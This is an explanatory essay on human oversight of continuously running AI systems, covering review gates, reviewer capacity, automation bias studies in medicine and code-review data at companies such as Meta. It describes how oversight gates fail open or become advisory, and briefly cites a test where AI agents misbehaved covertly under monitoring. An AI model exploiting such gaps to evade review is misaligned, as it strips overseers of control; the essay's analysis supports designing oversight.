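# Human oversight of AI systems that run continuously inside operational decision-making

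## From AI tools used on request to AI that runs all the time

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch the system, judge what it produces and step in when something goes wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a job that an organisation deliberately gives to someone, who intervenes when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. With a chatbot, oversight mostly happens without anyone being assigned to it, because the person who types a request also reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

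Intelligence agencies, military headquarters, hospitals and public offices now also use AI that runs continuously inside their software and issues assessments, alerts and drafts as new data arrives, without anyone prompting it. The Maven Smart System, which combines US military intelligence feeds into one view, works this way, as do hospital warning systems that score every patient on a ward. Headquarters, wards and dispatch centres are operational decision environments, which are settings where people act on incoming information under time pressure.

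An invoked tool is an AI that produces something only when a person asks. An embedded system is an AI that runs continuously inside a working system and issues outputs without a request for each one. An output is anything the AI issues, including an alert, a ranking, a draft or a changed database entry. A product is an output, or a document built from outputs, that an organisation releases to someone who will rely on it. The same language model can be used in both arrangements, for example to answer an officer's questions on request and to rewrite a database continuously.

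### An operations order, drafted on request

The staff of a US 101st Airborne Division brigade wrote three complete operations orders with AI help, each in about 23 hours, during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. An operations order tells the units below a headquarters what to do, when and where. The Army expects a headquarters to leave two-thirds of the planning time to those units, so hours saved at brigade level matter. Three captains from the staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the work for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

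At the start of one planning cycle, an AI tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the staff sent its battalions a complete warning order (the early notice that lets them start preparing) within an hour. Twelve hours into the cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded what they said, and thirty minutes later an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders had turned the transcript into a first draft in the correct format. The executive officer also used an AI tool to generate awkward questions about the plan, which he took into a staff meeting. The officers built the possible courses of action by hand, and AI had no part in setting the commander's intent, authorising fires, accepting risk or signing orders.

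The captains list serious errors in the drafts, including wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement), names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, the captains write, "because they refused to treat AI output as validated".

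The arrangement made this discipline easier. The chiefs knew a draft was coming and what it should contain because the staff had just talked the plan through. The text did not change while they read it, and it did not bind the battalions until an officer signed it. However, this is the staff's own account of an exercise on connected, unclassified systems with no enemy interference. It lists errors that people found but not how many they missed, so it shows that such checking can work, but not how often.

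The captains worried most about polished text that is wrong and gives no sign of it. Such text is dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, a chief might skim a clean paragraph and accept a false grid reference, or never ask about a river crossing because the draft does not mention one.

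### A threat picture that rewrites itself

In an invented example, a headquarters has a platform that maintains a threat picture, a shared map of where enemy forces probably are and what they are probably doing. Every five minutes the platform takes in new sensor reports and messages, merges those that seem to concern the same object, revises its estimates and overwrites the old entries. A route planner uses the map to reroute a convoy. An alerting program uses the same map and moves one vehicle up the watch officer's list. A drafting tool uses the list to write the morning summary, which the commander reads at seven.

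At Fort Polk, somebody had requested the draft and was waiting for it, knew what it was for and had a reason to notice if it looked odd. Nobody requests the versions of that map, so they have no such reviewer unless the headquarters appoints one. An update every five minutes makes 288 versions a day. If a careful check of one version takes ten minutes, two people must be checking at all times to keep up.

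Continuously running AI also leaves no fixed text to examine. Two officers can argue over the same sentence of an operations order, and an investigator can read it a year later, but the map that the route planner used at 06:10 is gone by 06:15 unless somebody stored it.

There is also no clear moment of acceptance. A signature turns a draft order into the brigade's order, but in the invented headquarters the route planner's software used the map entry as soon as it read it, and the convoy may be on the road by the time the commander opens the summary. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in government offices. When a system acts over a period instead of answering once, responsibility shifts from separate decisions to a continuing process, and it becomes harder to attribute a particular result to a particular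 person. The overseer's work also changes from judging a finished result to watching a process and interrupting it while it runs.

The platform's outputs can also feed back into it as inputs. Suppose that at 06:00 the platform merges two blurred sightings into one "probable air defence battery". The convoy changes roads, and the summary gives the battery as the reason. The platform also processes the headquarters' messages, so it treats the summary as a new report of a battery and raises its confidence. The weak guess now appears to have independent support, although that support came from the guess itself. Intelligence officers call this error circular reporting, and people also make it without computers. In an embedded system, it can happen between two refreshes, before anyone has read anything.

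Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that we should judge a configured system, which they write as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools, checks and permissions around the model. E is the environment in which the system works, and U is the user or institution that gives it authority. A change in any of the four, such as an update to the model or harness, can change the output. As evidence for the harness, they cite SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. Its designers found that the commands and feedback they gave the model affected its results even when the model stayed the same.

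A headquarters or public office often uses a model that belongs to someone else. Rystrøm and colleagues note that outside providers usually train general-purpose models, and that the agency using one can neither fully inspect nor fully control it. A supplier's update could therefore change how readily the invented platform merges two sightings into one object, without any visible change to the map. People who read every answer from a tool they use on request have at least some chance of noticing such a change. Drift is the general name for a change in a system's performance over time, whether it comes from the data, the model or the surroundings.

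A system that runs all the time is not necessarily powerful. Zhu and Cai separate three properties that discussions of "autonomy" tend to blur: how much authority the system has to change things, how long its goals and memory persist, and how directly its actions affect the live world. A ward alarm may run for years but only advise a nurse. The threat picture also looks like advice because it is only a map, but it changes a shared record that other programs act on, so it has more authority than its owners may realize they granted.

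### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight is usually described as either in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. The Fort Polk section chiefs were in the loop, but a lone watch officer beside the threat picture can at best be on the loop.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal roles, and Faas and colleagues adopt the distinction. The process cannot produce an output without the person in the loop. The person on the loop is not needed for normal operation but can prevent, change or override outputs. It follows that oversight proper is the role of the person on the loop, although "a human in the loop" is often the phrase used to reassure people. Someone who must approve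 every output is part of the process, and if they approve outputs as a matter of routine, they provide no oversight.

That standard is demanding, and it doesn't specify when the person on the loop acts. Baum and Laux allow for watching in real time, reviewing logs afterwards, and setting limits before the system runs. Reviewing the logs would come too late for the convoy. A limit set beforehand, such as barring the platform from announcing a battery based on two blurred sightings, would have applied to all 288 versions even if nobody was awake.

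They also ask whether overseers still form their own judgment or whether the system's way of representing things has become part of how they judge. A watch officer who knows the enemy's positions only from the platform's map has very little to check the map against.

### The CIA's machine-written report and its "coworkers"

Years before ChatGPT, the US Director of National Intelligence sponsored a public contest for programs that could imitate an intelligence analyst's report. The best entry, by a French programmer, looked good but made little sense, according to Breaking Defense.

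In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. Semafor's headline was *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico story, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". These descriptions could refer to different events, since a report that no human wrote may still have had a human editor. Defense One's account does not identify the report's subject, reviewer or readers. In any case, one such report does not amount to an embedded system, since someone at the agency presumably told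 the AI to produce it.

The CIA's plans matter more here than the single report. Ellis said the agency would put AI "coworkers" inside its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends. An analyst can ask for an edit when one is needed, but sorting and flagging are most useful when they run without being asked, and they determine what the analyst sees first. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covered the same story, reported that humans would still be "looped into the process", which could mean that a person approves everything or only glances at a dashboard.

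In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), director John Ratcliffe was just as firm that only people can decide which path to follow. He called technology "an embedded—and lasting—part of our work" and said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. That works only if someone can see when the course is wrong.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), from the agency's digital directorate, would go further. In the traditional intelligence cycle, officers collect information, analyse it and then pass it to customers. Their paper, *Emergent Intelligence*, proposes replacing this cycle with a real-time exchange in which all three activities happen at once. This would remove the handovers between stages, where a supervisor has traditionally had the chance to say no.

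### When AI shapes the question

So far the AI's contribution has been something people could in principle identify, such as a draft or a map entry. A researcher inside the US intelligence community argued in June 2026 that AI's more important influence comes earlier. In her view, older technologies such as new sensors and faster computers mostly changed what went into analysis, while people still did the reasoning and arguing. Generative AI proposes hypotheses, summarises and builds a narrative, so it affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, before they formally begin their analysis.

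A colleague can do that too, but in her view the system differs because it enters the reasoning repeatedly, with the same habits, a memory and far greater reach. It therefore shapes both individual judgments and how a line of thought develops over months. She expects analysts to give too much weight to confident prose and drift towards mainstream readings, and junior staff to lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn the trade. The analyst spends less time interpreting evidence and more time judging interpretations that a machine has already produced.

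Her remedies include structured dissent, the use of several models, and audit logs. The remedy that affects readers most directly is a rule that analysts mark which parts of their work came from AI and describe the prompts they used. The article makes an argument but offers no measurements, so the strength of these effects remains unknown. The marking rule also fits invoked tools much better than embedded ones. An embedded system may have no prompt written by the analyst, only standing instructions that an engineer set up long before. And if the AI only influenced which questions seemed worth asking, the finished paper contains no AI-written sentence for the analyst to mark.

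### The case for one more tool

Many practitioners would find this exaggerated. NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publishing house, observes that warfare used algorithms even before computers. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Decision makers cannot sit in a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and do much of the interpretation. Ministers have never been able to check most of what they read in an assessment. On this view, a machine adds one more stage to a long process of delegation, and the official who signs off is still responsible for all of it.

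The Fort Polk captains make the practical version of this argument. Army doctrine already assigns judgment and risk to the commander and supporting work to the staff, and the captains treat AI's work as staff work. A signature rule applies whether a lieutenant or a language model typed the paragraph. This is persuasive for tools used on request, though the captains do not think the existing rules are quite enough. They want version control, a single authoritative copy and named validators for each class of product, and they say a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't use AI.

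The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* defends the loss of the finished document. It argues that the traditional paper leaves out the most valuable part of the work, such as the rejected hypotheses and the weighing of sources, and that a searchable, auditable log of the analysis could keep it. This is a fair criticism of documents, and such a log would help an investigator, but a commander with four minutes is less likely to read it.

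The tool argument is weaker when a system produces no finished product for someone to sign off. Sign-off rules assume such a product, but the invented map updates continuously. An organisation could appoint someone to click "reviewed" every hour, but that record would be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped an output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while actual control is lost. NDU Press itself acknowledges that soldiers rely on analytic models "whether they know it or not", which makes it questionable to hold them responsible for the results.

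### Who checks, who answers, and how the reader knows

An officer who asks a model for a summary usually checks it, is accountable for using it and knows that a machine wrote it. When a model is embedded in operations and runs continuously, these no longer automatically go together, so the organisation has to decide who checks the output, who is accountable for using it and how people will know that a machine produced it.

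One way to check an AI system's outputs is a review gate, where a person or an automatic check must approve an output before it goes further. When outputs come too fast for gates, somebody has to monitor the system as a whole, including for drift.

The owner of an output is the person or body that must answer for it and its consequences. Rystrøm and colleagues name three possible owners in government: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. In the convoy case, a fourth possible owner is whoever connected the route planner to the map.

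A label is a visible notice that AI made or helped to make a product, and the US geospatial intelligence agency already uses one. Provenance is a more detailed record of where a piece of information came from and which people and machines changed it. A lineage record links a stored output to its inputs, the model version and the people who handled it. A label on the seven o'clock summary would show the commander that a machine drafted it, but he would need the lineage record, and time to open it, to learn that the reported air defence battery is based on two blurred sightings and an echo.

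## How a review gate works and how much it can check

Software companies have the most data on review gates, because AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) now write much of their code, and a proposed change normally waits for a reviewer before it joins the shared program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how these gates work and fail, drawing on published research and systems that Jarmak built.

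### The parts of a gate

A gate starts with a trigger, which is the rule for sending an output to review. In the invented headquarters with the threat map, the trigger could cover any new entry for an air defence battery. An output that doesn't match the trigger never reaches the reviewer. If the rule covers only new entries, the platform can upgrade an old one from "possible" to "probable" and nobody will review the change.

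The reviewer then needs evidence. A watch officer who sees only "air defence battery, 85% confidence" can only agree or guess. An officer who also sees the two blurred images, with their times and locations, might notice that both show the same lorry. Jarmak advises starting with the claims that would do harm if they were false, and asking what could disprove each one. An explanation counts as evidence only if it gives the reviewer something to check. A confidence figure can make the review worse unless someone has compared such figures with what turned out to be true. Zhu and Cai apply the same reasoning to systems that take actions. They say the check should compare the actual result with the objective, because asking the model whether it succeeded only produces another output from the same model.

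The reviewer can approve the output, change it, reject it or escalate it to someone with more knowledge or authority. If the officer moves the battery two kilometres north, nobody has yet checked the new position. Jarmak would require a new review whenever an edit changes what the approval allows. An escalation should include the name of the person who decides, the evidence, the options, what stays paused and what restarts it. Without these details, it is only a notification, which can go unread. Jarmak's own agents may wake their owner only with a question that has a one-line answer.

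The headquarters has to decide how much of the map to freeze while an officer reviews one doubtful battery. If it freezes the whole map, every convoy loses its updates, but if it freezes nothing, the convoy may already have turned off by the time the officer says no.

Finally, the gate needs an enforcement point, the place in the software where the reviewer's decision takes effect. The headquarters could restrict the route planner to entries with a current approval. The approval must be current because the officer approved the entry as it stood at 06:00, and the platform may have rewritten it by 06:05.

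### When a rejection stops nothing

Suppose the officer rejects the battery at 06:03 and the log records the rejection. The convoy turns anyway, because the route planner reads the platform's working table instead of the approved one. An auditor who counted rejections in the log would conclude that the gate was working. Jarmak calls this an advisory review, because the reviewer can object but cannot change what happens next.

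Engineers say that a gate fails open when it lets actions proceed even though a required check has not run. Jarmak built a queue with this fault, meant to hold actions that an AI agent was not allowed to take without human approval. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a component was missing, and that some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. In another of Jarmak's systems, an agent had to reproduce a bug before it could alter the code, but that requirement lapsed whenever one particular program was missing from the machine.

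A gate can also fail closed, meaning it holds everything back when something breaks. That is usually right for a payment or a software release, but less obviously right for a threat map, where a broken approval server would keep every new warning of enemy guns from reaching the convoys.

Testers can find these faults by deliberately breaking the gate in an isolated copy of the system. Jarmak recommends removing each component in turn, letting approvals expire and reviews time out, and trying every other route to the same action. A rejected action should fail on every route. To test the reviewer as well, Jarmak uses four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the person must have the power to stop the action, access to the relevant information, enough freedom to exercise judgment, and the intention to do the job. A queue too long to review properly undermines the reviewer's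 freedom to judge, even if the "reject" button works.

Jarmak admits that the evidence here is thin. The framework is a reasoned proposal that nobody has validated as a general test, so an organisation that adopts it can't assume that its gates work.

### Automatic checks and human attention

Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional gates. A mechanical gate blocks an action until a software condition is met, such as a valid signature. An attentional gate shows evidence to a person and requires that person to make a decision.

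Fixed rules and human reviewers fail in different ways. A rule that requires two sightings of every battery works as well at four in the morning as at noon, but it will accept two pictures of the same lorry. A reviewer might notice that the pictures show a lorry, but might also click "approve" without looking.

It therefore makes sense to have software check exact conditions and to save people for questions of judgment. Academic peer review is an example of what happens otherwise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two major computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Expert reviewers are likely to spend their time on the argument rather than on looking up whether each reference exists, which a program can do.

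AI reviewers blur this distinction because they run automatically but also interpret what they read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,800 past code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, without telling them there was a bug to find. On open-source code, the best reviewer's top five comments included the known bug in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from the same family five months earlier.

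Results fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs could be understood only with knowledge from outside the change. Large, mixed changes were also harder. Misleading descriptions or comments that came with the code fooled some AI reviewers. The test measures how many known bugs a reviewer finds, so a reviewer can score high and still raise many false alarms.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

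Suppose the platform issues 100 items an hour and a careful check takes 6 minutes. Each hour of operation then requires 600 minutes of checking, so the headquarters needs ten reviewers. If it has four, they have 240 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes per item.

If the four reviewers insisted on taking 6 minutes per item, they would clear 40 items an hour while 60 joined the queue. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, 240 items would be waiting. Clearing those would take another six hours, even if the platform issued nothing more.

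Ten is also a minimum, because it is enough only if items arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. Keeping ten seats filled around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness.

*Flow-by-Flow* makes the general argument that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and that the remedy is to limit what comes in. Choosing what to keep out is difficult because an AI's mistakes would affect the selection, while people would use up the time that the limit was meant to save.

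A fixed cap avoids this problem because nobody has to judge individual items. The headquarters could limit the platform to 40 items an hour, which its four reviewers can check properly. The map would then be less current, and a commander in a fast-moving battle may reasonably find that unacceptable.

### How many errors get through

The platform issues 1,200 items over a twelve-hour shift. If 2% are wrong, that makes 24 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors stop 14.4 of them on average, and the other 9.6 go out. Both percentages are assumptions, and the catch rate depends heavily on why people miss errors.

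The number of errors a gate stops also depends on how long reviewers spend on each item. If the four reviewers check 480 items carefully and let the other 720 through, they should stop about 5.8 of the 24 errors. Checking all 1,200 at 2.4 minutes each stops more only if they still catch more than 24% of the errors at that speed. The headquarters can't know which policy is better until it measures how many errors its own reviewers catch at each speed.

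Reviewers also reject some correct items. If they reject 1% of the 1,176 correct items in a shift, they hold back about 12 accurate warnings or positions, more than the number of wrong items they let through.

A second gate with the same 60% catch rate would cut the 9.6 remaining errors to about 3.8, but it would require roughly ten more reviewers. This assumes the gates are independent, meaning the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

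Two officers who consult the same faulty record are not independent. Suppose someone entered one sensor's picture twice, so the record lists two separate sightings of the battery. Both officers find two sightings and approve the entry. If all 9.6 remaining errors arise this way, the second gate stops none of them. If half do, it stops 60% of the other half, and about 6.7 errors still get through. The second officer would catch more errors by checking the original images, or a report from someone near the site, than by reading the first officer's notes.

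Even without a shared record, errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch tend to be hard for the next. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before a change went in, but only 64.2% of those people found later, which had escaped whatever human review took place. An AI reviewer would therefore be useful as a second gate, though somewhat less so than its overall score suggests.

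### Four ways to use reviewers' time

An organisation can review every item before release, only items above a risk threshold, a random sample, or items it has already released. The table applies these designs to the same shift of 1,200 items, with 24 errors, 6-minute checks and a 60% catch rate. The threshold row assumes a risk score that puts 60% of the errors among the riskiest tenth of items.

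| Design | Items checked | Reviewers needed | Errors stopped before release | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item before release | 1,200 | 10 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Riskiest 10% before release | 120 | 1 | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| Random 10% before release | 120 | 1 | 1.4 | 22.6 |
| Every item after release | 1,200 | 10 | 0 | 24, of which reviewers later find 14.4 |

When a reviewer checks everything, errors that look right still get through, and this design is the most likely to decay into rushed approval when volume rises. Reviewing only the items above a risk threshold makes far better use of the reviewer's time, but it releases every error that the risk score rates as safe. The table shows 9.6 of these errors, which even a careful reviewer cannot catch because they are never sent for review.

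The assumption about the risk score comes from Meta, where a model estimates how likely each code change is to cause a serious failure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Meta built its automatic review system, RADAR, after the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and after the share that colleagues reviewed within a day fell.

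Most AI-written changes must clear three layers before RADAR can approve them. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas such as code subject to financial controls. The risk score must then fall below a threshold, and a language model must read the change, find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any layer goes to a person. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which someone can still reject them. Meta also caps how many changes each set of AI instructions can release in a day.

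RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers later reverted (undid) RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures suggest that Meta can pick out safe changes. They don't show that the automatic reviewer is as good as a human one, because people reviewed the riskier changes. Meta also loosened one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, give combined failure rates instead of rates before and after, so it is hard to tell whether the looser threshold let more errors through.

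Some experimental evidence supports concentrating on suspicious cases. Jarmak reports a test by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents misbehaved covertly. With false alarms fixed at 1% of harmless cases, sending people only the flagged cases caught about 15% more of the misbehaviour than having them oversee everything. However, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions, which could fill the reviewers' queue again.

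Reviewing a random sample stops few errors, because most errors fall outside the sample. But the selection doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is risky, so the review can reveal errors in decisions with low risk scores and help estimate how often the system is wrong.

When review happens after release, every error takes effect before a reviewer can catch it. Meta lets its engineers release some of their own low-risk changes immediately and have a colleague review them later. This suits software because engineers can usually undo a change. A mistake in the morning summary is also harmless if someone corrects it before the commander reads it at 07:00, but a correction at 07:30 is too late if a convoy has already driven into an ambush.

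### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging adds the change to the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

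Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. How much of this increase AI caused is less certain because the developers chose when to start using it, but the main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The pull requests also became larger, which is evidence that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

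Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting.

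Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers had not become lazy. The number of changes that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

The queue for careful review did not get faster either. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, more than 114 hours at the worst point, and more than 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through that queue.

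This was one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, but thin review is common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across code from 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detectable AI use. Pull requests with AI-written code typically had a human review rate 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that review depends more on who submits the code, and how much they submit, than on whether AI wrote it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

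### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts also fell slightly. An executive could take this as proof that the lighter review was good enough.

The merge rate is weak evidence because reviewers control it. If they become more lenient, it rises whatever the quality of the changes. A revert is more informative because it happens after release, when someone has noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo that change instead of patching it. A large increase in obviously broken code would probably have raised the revert rate.

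The study also found that within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same body of code than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs. This comparison is rough because the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the merged change.

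A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence of the quality of review. If 2% of changes are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them, 0.8% of all changes go out wrong. If better AI models halve the errors to 1% and reviewers now catch only 20% of them, the result is also 0.8%. The revert rate stays the same even though the share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen by two-thirds.

The rate can also look better than it should while output is growing, because new changes enter the total before anyone has had time to find their faults. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, may never lead to a revert. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out problems that take longer to appear.

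The headquarters with the threat map would lack even this measure, because its platform can overwrite a false battery before anyone notices the error.

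## What human reviewers catch and miss

A headquarters that designs a review gate on the assumption that reviewers will catch 60% of errors needs to know whether real reviewers do. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant mistakes in an AI's advice and count how many doctors follow the bad advice.

### Following a wrong output and missing what the system did not flag

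*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) divides errors caused by automation bias into commission errors, when someone adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, when someone overlooks a problem the system did not flag. A review gate can help only with commission errors, because an enemy battery that the platform never reported produces no item to review.

Parasuraman and Manzey gave the usual explanation in 2010, after reviewing studies of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, people rely on automated advice without checking it because other tasks compete for their limited attention. They check least when they are busy, so an officer who is also answering two radios will probably check fewer map entries than one who has only the map.

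A system's good record makes it easier for reviewers to skip checks. If the last 200 entries were right, checking the next one will almost certainly find nothing, and a reviewer who stops checking loses nothing until an error occurs. People also defer more when an output is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

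Fluent wording probably adds to the problem, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident, well-written text makes doctors less careful, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After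 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups looked at the AI's suggestions, which was optional. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was probably about 28 points, twice the average across all cases. The course clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

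Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites medical sources, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those 48 the physician gave up the right answer.

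Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts judged each image alone, then judged it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Their estimates improved overall, but wrong AI estimates led them to abandon correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had found rates of 6% to 11%. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

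An AI's estimate can also pull a person's judgment without reversing it, an effect known as anchoring. Psychologists measure the pull with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their initial estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A pathologist who starts at 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and another study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimate of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. In their own experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first judgment, and the AI's weight grew under time pressure.

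Moving halfway toward the advice is reasonable when the advice is good and independent of the person's own estimate. The platform's advice is not independent when a watch officer's own estimate comes from the platform's map.

An older experiment produced the largest effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of mammograms inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions and set their error rate, these figures show how people respond to advice they have learned to trust, but not how often a working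 product would mislead hospital staff.

### Why reported rates differ so much

Trials can report little harm from wrong AI answers because the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI for reading lung tissue. Wrong AI answers misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists 10% of the time when it was wrong.

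The reversal rate in the dermatology study depends on the denominator. The study's published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians' 17 reversals are 2.3% of all decisions, 18% of the decisions in which CORA was wrong, and 35% of those in which CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right.

A hospital whose AI is rarely wrong will see little harm overall, even if its doctors are poor at catching errors. To plan a review gate, an organisation needs to know what share of wrong outputs reviewers stop, and it can't learn that from a low overall error rate, or from a flat revert rate in software.

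### Whether the reviewer improves on the machine

In the counts from Chanda and colleagues, CORA alone gave the right answer in 87.5% of the decisions, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians kept their own right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. But they also kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right, and in six cases they changed a right answer that matched CORA's. In total they made 128 errors, 36 more than if they had accepted every CORA answer unread.

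Other trials have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

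All of these tests favour the machine because a written case already contains the relevant facts, while a doctor on a ward can gather more by examining the patient again or telephoning a relative. CORA's questions also came from public test sets that its underlying model may have seen in training. On free-text questions from newer case reports, a model from the same family scored 62.2% with the same look-up system. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that reviewers have more to contribute when a case is new.

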